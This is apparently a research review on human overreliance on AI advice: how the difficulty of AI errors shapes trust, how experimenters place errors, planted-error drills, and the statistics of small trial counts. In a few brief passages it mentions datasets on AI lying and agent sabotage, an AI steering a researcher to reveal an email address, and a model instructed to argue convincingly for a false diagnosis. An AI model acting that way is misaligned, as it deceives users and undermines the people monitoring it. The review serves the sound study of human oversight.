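The difficulty of an AI's errors may also change what people believe about the AI. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022) showed people single sentences that shoppers had written about either a laptop or a jacket. Participants said whether the label given with each sentence was correct. The researchers did not tell them who or what had produced the labels, so strictly speaking, the study was about advice from an unknown source.

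In an earlier test, at least ten workers classified each sentence without seeing a label. The researchers called a sentence easy if all of them classified it correctly, difficult if about 70–80% did, and impossible if about 40–60% did. "It needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too" was easy, while "I am going to buy a new cheap one" was impossible.

The main experiment had 225 participants in five groups of 45. Three groups saw the same 30 sentences, of which ten were easy, ten difficult and ten impossible. Each of these groups saw eight wrong labels, so accuracy was 73% in all three, but the errors fell on easy sentences in one group, difficult sentences in another and impossible sentences in the third. Afterwards, participants estimated how many labels had been right.

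The table also shows roughly how many wrong labels each group accepted. These numbers are estimates because the published figures combine the eight wrong labels with two right ones. The estimates assume that people accepted the two right labels as often as other groups accepted right labels on the same kind of sentence.

| Errors on | Perceived accuracy | Wrong labels accepted (estimate) | Wrong answers without any label |
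|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | 1% | 0% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 50% | about 20–30% |
| Impossible sentences | 78% | 64% | about 40–60% |

People thought the labels were less accurate when the errors were easy to spot. They may have noticed more errors rather than judged easy ones more harshly. The group with errors on easy sentences rejected about 11 of the 30 labels and later estimated that about ten had been wrong. The group with errors on impossible sentences accepted most of the wrong labels, so it had fewer errors to remember. Papenmeier and colleagues also suggest that obvious mistakes come to mind more easily when people estimate accuracy.

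Participants agreed with 67% of the labels on the ten impossible sentences when eight of those labels were wrong. Papenmeier and colleagues compare this with an expected 20%, the share of labels that were right. This exaggerates the influence of the labels, because only someone who knew every answer would agree with 20%. People who cannot classify the sentences would agree with about half by chance. The labels still had some influence, closer to 17 percentage points than 47, and several participants wrote that they had said yes when in doubt.

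Two other groups saw only correct labels. Participants estimated the AI's accuracy at 95% when all the sentences were easy, but only 82% with the mixed set. People can therefore underestimate an AI that makes no mistakes if they cannot confirm its answers.

### Failures that people know about

Dreyfuss and Raux removed the problem of unnoticed errors by telling people whether an AI had succeeded. Participants estimated the chance that an agent would solve a maths question, learned whether it had solved a different question, and then revised their estimate. For 911 participants the agent was ChatGPT, and for 222 it was a randomly chosen person.

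Participants expected both humans and ChatGPT to do worse on questions that people find hard. They lowered their estimates more after a failure on an easy question and raised them more after a success on a hard one. This makes sense for humans, since someone who fails an easy question will probably struggle with harder ones. But the version used, ChatGPT 3.5, solved 82% of the full set of questions. Its success was unrelated to how hard people found them, so a failure on an easy question should not have lowered estimates more than a failure on a hard one.

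Dreyfuss and Raux also found an effect on behaviour in a field experiment with a parenting chatbot. They showed 905 current or expecting parents wrong answers from real conversations. All the answers were equally useless, but some seemed more reasonable to a human. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw unreasonable mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use the chatbot.

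### Bids for a tool that fails on simple or complex diagrams

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (April 2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected a similar effect with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Their 577 participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures fell on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Complexity depended on the number of boxes and on whether the connections branched, so difficulty here mainly meant effort. Participants predicted each outcome before seeing it, and then saw a summary of the tool's performance.

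In the next phase, participants could pay to use the tool. They earned $0.50 if it drew the required diagram from their instructions. They bid the most they would pay, and the computer picked a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid that price and used the tool. This gives people a reason to bid what using the tool is worth to them, because their bid determines whether they buy but not the price they pay.

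| | Mean bid |
|---|---|
| One failure in ten | $0.27 |
| Three failures in ten | $0.24 |
| Five failures in ten | $0.21 |
| Failures on easy diagrams | $0.23 |
| Failures on hard diagrams | $0.25 |

Participants bid significantly less after three failures than after one (p = 0.009), and less again after five (p = 0.028). Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference (p = 0.161 in a one-sided test). If participants cared only about their average winnings, their bids after one, three and five failures correspond to expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%. These rates fall much less than the 90%, 70% and 50% that participants had watched. Dislike of risk or doubts about their own instructions could have kept the bids low.

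Despite this result, the difficulty of the errors may still matter. The estimate's standard error was about one cent, so the data are compatible with easy failures lowering bids by around three cents, which is as much as two additional failures lowered them. The researchers had designed the experiment to detect a difference of about five cents.

Some of their other results did depend on difficulty. Before and after the experiment, participants answered questions such as whether AI increases their productivity. Failures on easy diagrams had a slightly worse effect on these answers (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five failures bid less if the failures had been on easy diagrams. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, so it needs a separate test.

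### Why these outcomes are not overreliance rates

A bid measures willingness to use a tool before it has produced anything. Someone who bids $0.40 may inspect the diagram carefully and reject it if it is wrong, while someone who bids $0.10 and gets the tool may accept whatever it draws. A high bid is also reasonable if the tool usually works, whereas an overreliance rate covers only cases where the AI is wrong.

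Perceived accuracy need not predict how people treat a particular wrong answer. In the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, the group with the lowest perceived accuracy also accepted the fewest wrong labels. Both results probably arose because the wrongly labelled sentences were easy, not because distrust protected the group. In the earlier test, people working without the AI classified all of those sentences correctly.

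Beliefs and bids can still matter for overreliance on later cases. Someone who considers an AI inaccurate should be less willing to accept its advice, whether that advice is right or wrong. To measure this effect, researchers could first show one group AI errors on easy cases and another group AI errors on hard cases, then compare how often each group accepts the AI's wrong advice on the same new cases.

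### Reconciling beliefs and bids

The simplest explanation for the different results of Papenmeier and colleagues and Anthis and colleagues is that only Anthis and colleagues told people about the AI's errors. Without feedback, people overlook errors on ambiguous sentences, so an AI that makes such errors seems more accurate. In the diagram experiment, everyone saw how often the tool had failed, and a missing box counted as a failure whether the diagram was simple or complex. The experiments also varied different kinds of difficulty, with one changing how ambiguous the sentences were and the other how much effort the diagrams took.

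This cannot be the whole explanation, because people in the maths experiment also learned about every failure and still gave more weight to the easy ones. But they reported their beliefs after learning about a single answer, while participants in the diagram experiment had seen ten attempts in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easy to notice. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with unusual weaknesses if they can clearly see what they are.

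Averaging the bids could also hide an effect. Participants bid on eight diagrams: two easy, four of medium difficulty and two hard. Someone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams might bid 10 cents on each easy one, 25 on each medium one and 40 on each hard one. Someone who saw it fail on complex diagrams might bid 40, 25 and 10. Both would bid 25 cents on average, even though one expects the tool to fail on easy diagrams and the other expects it to fail on hard ones.

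The averages could also be equal if people judge how good the AI is overall and pay little attention to which cases it got wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. Anthis and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could compare the bids for easy and hard diagrams separately. If participants learned the pattern, the group that saw failures on easy diagrams should bid less than the other group on easy diagrams and more on hard ones. If they judged only how good the AI was overall, the two groups should bid about the same on both.

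## How experimenters choose the AI's errors

Few researchers deliberately vary the difficulty of the AI's errors, but every study of overreliance needs error trials, in which the AI's advice is wrong. Researchers can show a trained model's own mistakes, select some of them, or simulate an AI and decide where it errs. Each choice affects how many errors fall on cases that people find hard, which can greatly change the reported rates.

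### One person, three placements

Suppose a participant judges 50 cases, each with two possible answers. On the 25 easy cases, the participant is right 95% of the time unaided (h = 0.95) and switches to the AI's answer in 10% of disagreements (s = 0.1). On the 25 hard cases, h is 0.55 and s is 0.5. The AI makes ten errors, so its accuracy is 80%.

The formula (1 − h) + h·s gives an overreliance rate of 14.5% on easy cases and 72.5% on hard ones. The overall rate depends on how many of the ten errors are on hard cases.

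| Placement of the ten errors | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 easy, 1 hard | 20.3% | 15.3% | 47% | 88% | 83.7% |
| 5 easy, 5 hard | 43.5% | 13.5% | 46% | 75% | 80.5% |
| 1 easy, 9 hard | 66.7% | 11.7% | 44% | 56% | 77.3% |

The overreliance rate more than triples from the top row to the bottom, although the person's behavior and the AI's accuracy stay the same. RSR falls by about 31 points. RAIR barely changes because it counts only cases where the person was wrong at first, and nearly all of those are hard regardless of which cases the AI gets wrong.

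Discrimination (d′), calculated from RAIR and RSR, falls from about 1.1 in the top row to 0.6 in the middle row and zero in the bottom row, although the person's ability to judge the AI's advice is the same in every row. Final accuracy exceeds the AI's 80% in the top row but falls below it in the bottom row, so whether human review helps also depends on where the experimenters place the AI's errors.

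### Using a trained model's errors

The most direct method is to take a random sample of the cases a model handles and show its advice unchanged. If the AI in the example is right on 80% of cases, a sample of 50 will contain about ten errors, and they will tend to be on the kinds of cases this AI usually gets wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, come close to this. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets, most of them related to checking AI behaviour, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, each with a short rationale. Sonnet itself answered 65.3% of the questions correctly. The researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so errors are more common in this collection than in a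 random sample of the questions people ask such models.

The human answer was the most common answer among three raters. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, this answer was right 36.7% of the time without AI and 20.6% of the time with the candidates. On questions that Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the candidates. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of wrong advice, because the comparison was not a randomised experiment and the researchers classified questions by Sonnet's separate answers, which could differ from the candidates raters saw.

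Natural samples contain few errors when the AI is accurate. In the hotel experiment, for example, 16 random reviews would have contained about two errors instead of the eight that participants saw. Showing errors more often than they naturally occur is called oversampling.

If researchers draw the extra errors at random from all of a model's errors, oversampling need not change the overreliance rate. Suppose the AI in the example makes 90% of its errors on hard cases, and a researcher includes 20 errors among the 50 cases instead of 10. The overreliance rate stays at 66.7% as long as the person's habits stay the same. But the sample now contains 30 hard cases instead of 25, so the person's unaided accuracy falls from 75% to 71%. Final accuracy falls from 77%, which was below the AI's 80%, to 66%, which is above the AI's new accuracy of 60%.

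Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, oversampled errors indirectly by selecting the questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. They wanted to test AI assistance where the model most needed human help. The model's accuracy was 68.9% on the full test set and 37.7% on this subset. Individual participants' unaided accuracy also dropped, from 43.5% to 28.4%.

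If experimenters select cases where the AI's confidence was low, this affects the cases with right advice too. Underreliance rates and RAIR then measure how people treat advice on unusually difficult questions. Experimenters can avoid this problem by sampling at random from the cases with right advice and, separately, from those with wrong advice.

Researchers can also choose which of a model's errors to use, based on what suits their experiment. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, left out biographies on which volunteers tended to make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer. In the example, a researcher who wants both easy and hard cases might pick five easy and five hard errors. All ten would be real AI mistakes, but the study would report an overreliance rate of 43.5% for a person whose rate would be 66.7% on a random sample of the AI's errors.

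### Simulating the AI

Some experiments simulate the AI's advice instead of using a model. Raees and Papangelis found simulated AIs in seven of the 22 studies they reviewed in April 2026 and actual systems in the other 15. They doubt that simulations fully reproduce how real systems behave or how people respond to them. But an actual system's errors in an experiment may still not be natural, as the hotel experiment shows.

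*Adjust for Trust*, first released in February 2025, left the AI's errors to chance. In one task, laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and in another, doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. Both tasks used a two-step design and showed a confidence figure beside each prediction. Participants learned the correct answer after every problem.

For each problem, the researchers chose the AI's confidence at random between 50% and 95%, with every value equally likely. They then made the AI right with that probability, so a prediction shown with 85% confidence had an 85% chance of being right. This gives an expected accuracy of 72.5%. They generated ten sequences of 30 problems for each task this way, and the AI was right on 71% of the problems.

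They also simulated an overconfident AI for the science questions. They first drew the confidence figure to display, then drew the AI's probability of being right from between 50% and that figure. This AI's expected accuracy was 65%, and its actual accuracy was 64%.

Neither procedure accounts for problem difficulty, so the AI is as likely to fail on a question that everyone can answer as on one that most people get wrong. In the 50-case example, random errors would on average split evenly between easy and hard cases and give an overreliance rate of 43.5%.

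When ten errors are placed at random, between three and seven fall on hard cases in about 93% of draws, giving overreliance rates from 32% to 55%. If everyone in a study sees the same draw, chance alone could produce any rate in this range. *Adjust for Trust* reduces this problem by randomly assigning each participant to one of the ten sequences. In the example, averaging over ten independent draws would usually give a rate within about three points of 43.5%.

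Experimenters who place the AI's errors at random still influence the results through the questions and wrong answers they choose. For the science task, the researchers read through the questions and kept 39 that were challenging but understandable. They also kept only the most plausible wrong option for each, so every AI error was an answer that could tempt a person. If the researcher in the 50-case example kept only the hard cases and then placed errors at random, the overreliance rate would be 72.5%.

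Other researchers script the errors. Papenmeier and colleagues put all the wrong labels on sentences of one difficulty, and Carragher and Hancock placed a simulated system's errors on the face pairs that a real system would be most likely to get wrong. Scripts can also depend on the participant's answers. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, the AI always recommended the option the participant had not chosen, so it was wrong only when the participant's first answer was right.

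With that script, the person in the example would have an overreliance rate of only 25%, because no error trial includes a mistake they had already made. RAIR and RSR would be 46% and 75%, the same as with evenly spread errors. The script gets as much information as possible from each trial about how people respond to disagreement, but its overreliance rate cannot be compared with one from a study where the person and the AI can make the same mistake.

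### How much human and AI errors overlap

Random errors are a poor substitute for real ones if people and AI tend to fail on the same cases, and recent measurements suggest that they often do. In the data from Shi and colleagues, Sonnet and people working without AI were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. These people were right on about 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right and 37% of those it got wrong.

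On a two-option task, people with these accuracies who ignored the AI would have an overreliance rate of 63%. The formula that assumes independent errors would underestimate this rate at 37.5%. Many of the questions had more than two options, so the real rate of matching wrong answers was probably lower than 63%.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5-mini, even among questions on which the model had low confidence. On these questions, participants without AI were right 43.5% of the time when the model was right and 19.3% of the time when it was wrong.

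Some of the overlap may come from wrong reference answers. Shi and colleagues required datasets to have at least 90% accurate labels, which allows up to 10% of labels to be wrong. When a label is wrong and the person and the AI both give the true answer, they appear to share an error. As AI improves, wrong labels account for a larger share of its recorded errors, so an experiment that oversamples those errors also oversamples wrong labels.

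Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured how much the errors in numerical forecasts by people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models overlap. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall together exactly, and 0 would mean that they have no tendency to do so.

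Something unusual about the data may have contributed to the 0.96 correlation. ForecastBench questions have yes-or-no outcomes, so someone who always answered 50% would have a mean squared error of 0.25. The human forecasts had an error of 0.514, about twice as large. The two results still show that overlap measured on one task cannot be assumed to hold for another.

The overlap can also change with the prompt. When Byun and Wilder told the model to reason in a contrarian way, the correlation fell to 0.50 on ForecastBench and −0.34 on the survey experiments. An experimenter who changes a language model's instructions between studies may therefore unintentionally change which cases it gets wrong.

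### Why errors coincide, and when they don't

People and AI often work from the same evidence. If a biography leaves out what someone does for a living, or a photograph is blurred, both have to guess. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) represents this with an overlap coefficient, which measures how much of the AI's information the person already knows. An AI that has mostly the same information as the person will tend to be misled by the same cases as the person.

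The same wrong answer can also seem plausible to both people and the AI. Shi and colleagues looked at questions where Sonnet's preferred candidate answer was wrong but another candidate it offered was right. Raters did not know which candidate Sonnet preferred, and the order was random. Of the raters' answers that matched a listed candidate, only 11% were correct on a dataset about detecting lies by AI models and 16% on one about emotional understanding in conversations. Random choice among three candidates would have given 33%. Raters may have found the wrong answer more convincing for the same reasons the model preferred it, or the model may have written more persuasive arguments for it.

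AI can also fail on tasks that people find easy. Xu and colleagues used a set of factual questions that required web searches. People were right and the model was wrong on 12 of them, and all 12 needed only one simple search, such as one for the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. The model did better on questions that required several linked facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year a particular politician was born.

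People and the model also made different errors when judging conversations where an AI might have a hidden aim. People noticed social manipulation that the model missed, such as steering a researcher towards revealing an email address, while the model detected technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links presented as educational resources. These patterns come from few cases, and the researchers found them by reading the disagreements afterwards, so other data would have to confirm them.

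In a third dataset, used to test whether people can spot sabotage by AI agents, people and the model disagreed about 60% of the time on whether sabotage had occurred. Given their accuracies, they would have disagreed about half the time if their errors were independent. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the AI's errors fell mainly on cases people also got wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux likewise found that ChatGPT 3.5's success on maths questions was unrelated to how hard people found them. Random errors would imitate ChatGPT 3.5 fairly well in this respect, but they would imitate Sonnet poorly on the questions Shi and colleagues used.

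The available measurements probably do not represent everyday use. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, which excludes tasks that people find trivial and AI gets wrong. Xu and colleagues left one dataset out of their main analysis because the model answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. Both teams mostly recruited online workers, and experts might correct mistakes that both these participants and the AI made.

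### What each design can support

When the AI errs at random, the correctness of its advice does not depend on how difficult the case is. *Adjust for Trust* filled the 300 places in its ten sequences of science questions from a pool of 39, so each question appeared about eight times on average. The AI with accurate confidence figures would have been wrong in roughly two of those appearances. Researchers can therefore compare how people respond to right and wrong advice on the same question, and the question's difficulty cannot explain any difference.

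When a study uses a model's own errors, everyone normally gets the same advice on a given question, so researchers cannot compare how people respond to correct and incorrect advice on that question. Measuring difficulty with a separate group that works without the AI helps researchers compare different questions, but two equally difficult questions can still differ in other ways.

Natural errors are better for estimating how many of a particular system's mistakes its users will accept. If the AI in the example makes nine of its ten errors on hard cases, the relevant overreliance rate is 66.7%. A laboratory study with random errors would report 43.5% and make human review look much safer than it is. For an AI that fails mainly on easy cases, the same study would make human review look less safe than it is.

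Researchers can correct for this by reporting results for easy and hard cases separately. Readers can then use rates like the 14.5% and 72.5% in the example to calculate the overall rate for an AI with a different mix of errors. This works only if people would treat that AI's advice in the same way, which they may not. Real errors, unlike random ones, often follow a pattern that people can learn. A random failure on a very easy case may also look absurd and make people doubt the AI's later advice.

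A simulated AI's confidence figures can guide people better than a real AI's. *Adjust for Trust* simulated one AI so that its displayed confidence was accurate. In the data from Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence distinguished right from wrong answers no better than chance on three datasets about deception. People who learned to check only low-confidence advice would do well with the simulated AI but miss many of GPT-5-mini's errors.

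Researchers can fairly test an explanation or an interface using the AI's natural errors. If they randomly assign people to two versions and both groups see the same errors, they can attribute a difference between the groups to the version. But the size of that difference depends on the errors. Suppose an explanation stops people from switching to wrong advice on easy cases but has no effect on hard ones. In the example, the overreliance rate falls by almost five points when the errors are evenly spread, but by only one point when nine of them are on hard cases. A researcher using natural errors could correctly conclude that the explanation does little to reduce overreliance on this AI, but not that it does little in general.

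The choice of errors should therefore depend on the research question. A hospital that wants to know how many of its own system's mistakes doctors will miss needs a representative sample of that system's errors. A researcher who wants to know whether people can judge advice needs to keep task difficulty from confounding the measurement. Carragher and Hancock's method lies between the two. Experimenters can place a simulated system's errors where a real system would make them, but the result is only as realistic as the rule for placing them.

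### Planted errors in working systems

Organisations can also test people during their normal work. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose secretly adding mistakes to an AI's output to see whether users reject them. They compare this to phishing simulations, in which companies send employees fake scam emails. Users who accept the planted advice are flagged as possibly overreliant, and the organisation can warn or train them. The paper does not report a trial with real users.

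Experimenters can write the AI's errors by hand or have a language model produce them. In one example, researchers instructed GPT-4o Mini to give a false answer with a convincing explanation. It wrongly answered aortic stenosis when asked which heart condition matched a patient's symptoms. Without the instruction, it usually gave the right answer, an atrial septal defect.

Planted errors of this kind fall on cases that the AI would normally get right. If its natural errors are mostly on hard cases, the planted ones will tend to be on easier cases. Suppose the AI in the 50-case example makes nine of its ten natural errors on hard cases, and the 40 cases it gets right include 24 easy ones and 16 hard ones. A person tested with errors planted at random among these 40 would accept about 38% of them, compared with 66.7% of the natural errors. The test would make the person look much better at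 catching the AI's errors than they are.

The instruction to be convincing could have the opposite effect, because a model that deliberately argues for a wrong answer may be harder to catch than one that makes an ordinary mistake. Organisations could avoid both problems by recording real errors that they discover later and showing those cases to users who have not seen them. But this record would lack the errors that nobody noticed, which are likely to be the hardest to detect.

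Hunter and colleagues recommend planting mistakes that are not too obvious but still bad enough to make the advice worse than what the user would have done alone. They suggest that investigators who cannot set a clear threshold plant a range of mistakes and treat a missed obvious one as stronger evidence of overreliance.

The example supports this advice. On easy cases, the person accepts 14.5% of planted errors, and in about two thirds of these they give up a right answer. On hard cases they accept 72.5%, but in more than half of these they would have given the same wrong answer alone. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following advice on a problem that the user would have solved more effectively without it. By this definition, many failures on hard cases are not overreliance, and identifying them in a drill requires knowing how the user performs unaided.

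Realism also conflicts with safety. An unannounced drill during ordinary work best shows how people behave, but a doctor who accepts a planted false diagnosis could harm a patient. Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers avoid running drills during emergencies, let some doctors suspend drills, and check afterwards that nobody acted on the false advice. For nuclear command and control, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

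Frequent drills could also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If a system is wrong in five of 100 cases and an organisation plants another five errors, users encounter twice as many mistakes. They may sensibly trust the system less and reject more of its good advice. Hunter and colleagues mention this risk of overcorrection and recommend debriefing users after each drill. Organisations would also need to record how often users reject correct advice.

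## What few error trials per participant can show

Each participant usually sees only a few AI errors, however carefully researchers choose them. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) lists 11 tasks from earlier studies that found overreliance. Participants judged between 20 and 50 cases in each task. If the AI is right in 80% of cases, each participant sees between four and ten error trials.

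### One participant's score

With 20 cases and an AI accuracy of 80%, a participant has four error trials, so their overreliance rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Someone who accepts half of all wrong advice in the long run will accept exactly two of the four only 38% of the time, and will score 0% or 100% one time in eight.

The standard error of a rate is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. For a true rate p and n independent trials, it is √[p(1 − p)/n]. With p = 50% and n = 4, the standard error is 25 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take 25 error trials, or 125 cases with this AI.

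Such scores often fail to rank people correctly. Suppose one participant accepts 30% of wrong advice in the long run and another accepts 60%. With four error trials each, they get the same score 19% of the time, and the more careful participant accepts more of the wrong advice 10% of the time. An organisation that flagged anyone who accepted at least three of four planted errors would flag the more careful participant 8% of the time and miss the other slightly more than half the time.

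### Measures that need a first answer

RSR leaves out error trials on which the person's first answer was wrong, so a participant with h = 0.7 averages 2.8 usable trials out of four. RAIR becomes unreliable for accurate people, whose first answers are rarely wrong. The table assumes 20 cases, an AI accuracy of 80% and independent errors.

| Unaided accuracy (h) | Average trials for RSR | Participants with none | Average trials for RAIR | Participants with none |
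|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.3% | 8.0 | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.8% | 4.8 | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | under 0.1% | 1.6 | 18.5% |

At h = 0.9, 18.5% of participants have no RAIR because their first answer was right on all 16 cases with right advice. If researchers drop them, the remaining participants are less accurate on average than those recruited. In a sample split evenly between h = 0.9 and h = 0.6, the more accurate group would shrink from 50% to 45% of the sample. The effect on mean RAIR can be small. If the more accurate group has a RAIR of 50% and the other group 40%, the mean falls from 45% to 44.5%.

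Dropping people does more harm when it affects the experimental groups differently. Suppose explanations teach participants about the task, raising their h to 0.9, compared with 0.8 in the group without explanations. The group with explanations would lose 18.5% of its members and the other group about 3%. Random assignment made the groups comparable, but dropping participants because of their first answers can undo this.

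Researchers can avoid empty denominators by pooling everyone's trials. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which reports an experiment on advice from large language models, calculates its rates for each condition across all participants. It also divides the share of right advice that people accepted after initially disagreeing by the corresponding share for wrong advice. With four error trials, this ratio would be undefined for many individuals. For example, a participant with h = 0.7 and s = 0.3 has a 39% chance of never switching to wrong advice, which would make the denominator zero.

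Pooling gives more weight to people with more qualifying trials, a drawback that Casolin and colleagues identified. It also produces no individual scores, so researchers cannot use it to study how people differ.

### Differences between people

Some of the variation in participants' scores is real, and some is luck. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences. If the true overreliance rates have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every participant has n equally difficult error trials, then:

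**Reliability = σ² / {σ² + [μ(1 − μ) − σ²]/n}**

The term after the plus sign is the variance that luck adds on average. Suppose the true rates average 40% and have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so σ² is 0.0225. With four error trials, luck adds 0.0544 and reliability is 0.29. With 20, luck adds 0.0109 and reliability is 0.67.

With four trials, the observed scores have a standard deviation of about 28 points, nearly twice that of the true rates. The best estimate of the true rate is about 58% for a participant who accepted all four wrong recommendations and about 28% for one who accepted none, even though a histogram of the observed scores would seem to show a mixture of very gullible and very sceptical people.

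Low reliability also weakens observed correlations. Suppose the true correlation between trust and overreliance is 0.5, and a questionnaire measures trust perfectly. The expected observed correlation is 0.5 times the square root of the overreliance measure's reliability, which is 0.27 with four error trials and 0.41 with 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, researchers would need about 105 participants with four error trials each, 44 with 20 each, or 29 if they could measure overreliance perfectly. Measurement error in real questionnaires weakens the correlation further.

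A study with 40 participants and four error trials each could therefore easily miss a substantial link between overreliance and trust, personality or expertise. If it does find a significant link, it probably overestimates the link's strength, because only an unusually large correlation would reach significance in so small a study.

### Group averages

Luck affects a group's average less than individual scores because it raises some participants' scores and lowers others'. With the same true rates and 60 participants, the standard error of the average is 3.6 points with four error trials each and 2.4 with 20. It would still be 1.9 if each person were measured perfectly. Researchers who cannot add error trials can recruit more people instead. With four error trials each, 138 participants give the same precision as 60 participants with 20 each.

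Comparing two groups takes more data than estimating one average. With 60 people in each group and four error trials per person, the true difference in overreliance would have to be about 14 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Studies usually have more trials with correct advice than with wrong advice, which makes changes in underreliance easier to detect than changes in overreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so 2,880 trials had correct advice and 960 had wrong advice.

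Explanations significantly raised acceptance of right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007), but did not significantly raise acceptance of wrong advice. The standard error was about 1.6 times as large for wrong advice, so the effect there had to be about 1.6 times as large to reach significance.

### Many people, the same four errors

A study can also include too few distinct AI errors, and recruiting more participants does not fix this. If 600 participants all see the same four errors, the researcher learns precisely how often people accept those four, but another four errors from the same AI might give a very different rate.

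The next table shows how large this problem can be. As before, the average overreliance rate is 40% and people's true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Rates now also vary between cases, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The last two columns give the standard error of the average, first when researchers treat these cases as the only ones that matter and then when they want to generalise to new people and new cases.

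| Participants | Error trials each | Distinct error cases | Standard error, same cases | Standard error, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 4 | 3.3 points | 10.5 points |
| 600 | 4 | 4 | 1.1 points | 10.1 points |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 2.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 60 | 4 | 40 | 3.6 points | 4.6 points |

Recruiting ten times as many participants barely improves the estimate for new cases. In the last row, each participant still has only four error trials, but the researchers spread 40 different errors across the sample. This lowers the standard error from 10.5 to 4.6 points without lengthening anyone's session. It doesn't make individual scores more reliable, and may make them less so, because some participants will happen to get harder errors than others.

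A spread of 20 points between cases is plausible. In the car experiment, the chance of a correct final decision had a similar spread across cars, although part of that spread arose because the AI was right about some cars and wrong about others.

The car experiment drew its trials from 64 listings, and the AI was wrong about 16 of them. The AI had assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its technical details alone and from both together. Participants rejected the AI's wrong overall advice in 46.5% of trials when the first two assessments disagreed, compared with 31.2% when those assessments agreed. Each percentage comes from about 480 trials. If all the trials were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in a million experiments.

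But the comparison uses only eight wrong listings of each kind. When the researchers compared the listings instead of the trials, the p-value was 0.086. They call this evidence weak and note that the difference also appeared when participants could not see the separate assessments. One set of eight may have contained errors that were easier to notice.

### Treating people and cases as samples

Psychologists have the same problem when they use a few words or faces to draw conclusions about words or faces in general. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) distinguishes fixed factors from random ones. A factor is fixed if the researcher is interested in its particular values, such as whether participants see an explanation. It is random if the values used are a sample from a larger set that the researcher could have used. Participants are nearly always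 a random factor, and cases should be one too if the conclusion is about an AI's errors in general.

Researchers often average each participant's answers across the cases and then run an ordinary test on the averages. Judd and colleagues explain that this can greatly increase the rate of false positives when the aim is to generalise beyond both the participants and the cases studied, and they believe that many failed replications result from it. Wolsiefer notes that, for psychological measures, an analysis that ignores variation between stimuli supports conclusions about new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli.

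The remedy is a mixed-effects model, which includes fixed effects and separate random effects for people and cases. For wrong advice, a simple version is:

**Log-odds that person i accepts wrong advice on case j = b₀ + b₁·x + uᵢ + vⱼ**

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and modelling them keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 100%. Here x is 1 if the person sees an explanation and 0 otherwise, so b₁ is the effect of the explanation. The term uᵢ is person i's general readiness to accept wrong advice, and vⱼ is how tempting the error on case j is. Fitting the model gives estimates of how much uᵢ varies across people and vⱼ across cases, which are used to calculate the uncertainty in b₁.

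The same approach works for switching. Researchers can include each disagreement as a separate row of data, with the correctness of the advice as another fixed effect. A participant with no disagreements then adds nothing to the estimate and doesn't need an arbitrary score.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* uses a model of this kind for whether the final decision was right. The standard deviation was 0.929 for cars and 0.0004 for participants, so accuracy depended a great deal on which car was judged, and who judged it made almost no measurable difference. If a typical participant gets a typical car right 65% of the time, they would get a car one standard deviation easier right 82% of the time, and one a standard deviation harder 42% of the time.

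The participants' scores support the same conclusion. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, and luck alone would produce about 12 points if everyone had a 64% chance of being right on each of 16 trials. Ranking these participants by accuracy would therefore have meant little. They may still have differed in how readily they followed the AI. Accuracy only partly reflects such differences, because following the AI more often gains correct answers when its advice is right and loses them when it is wrong. With this AI, someone who accepts both correct and incorrect advice 20 points more often is only 10 points more accurate.

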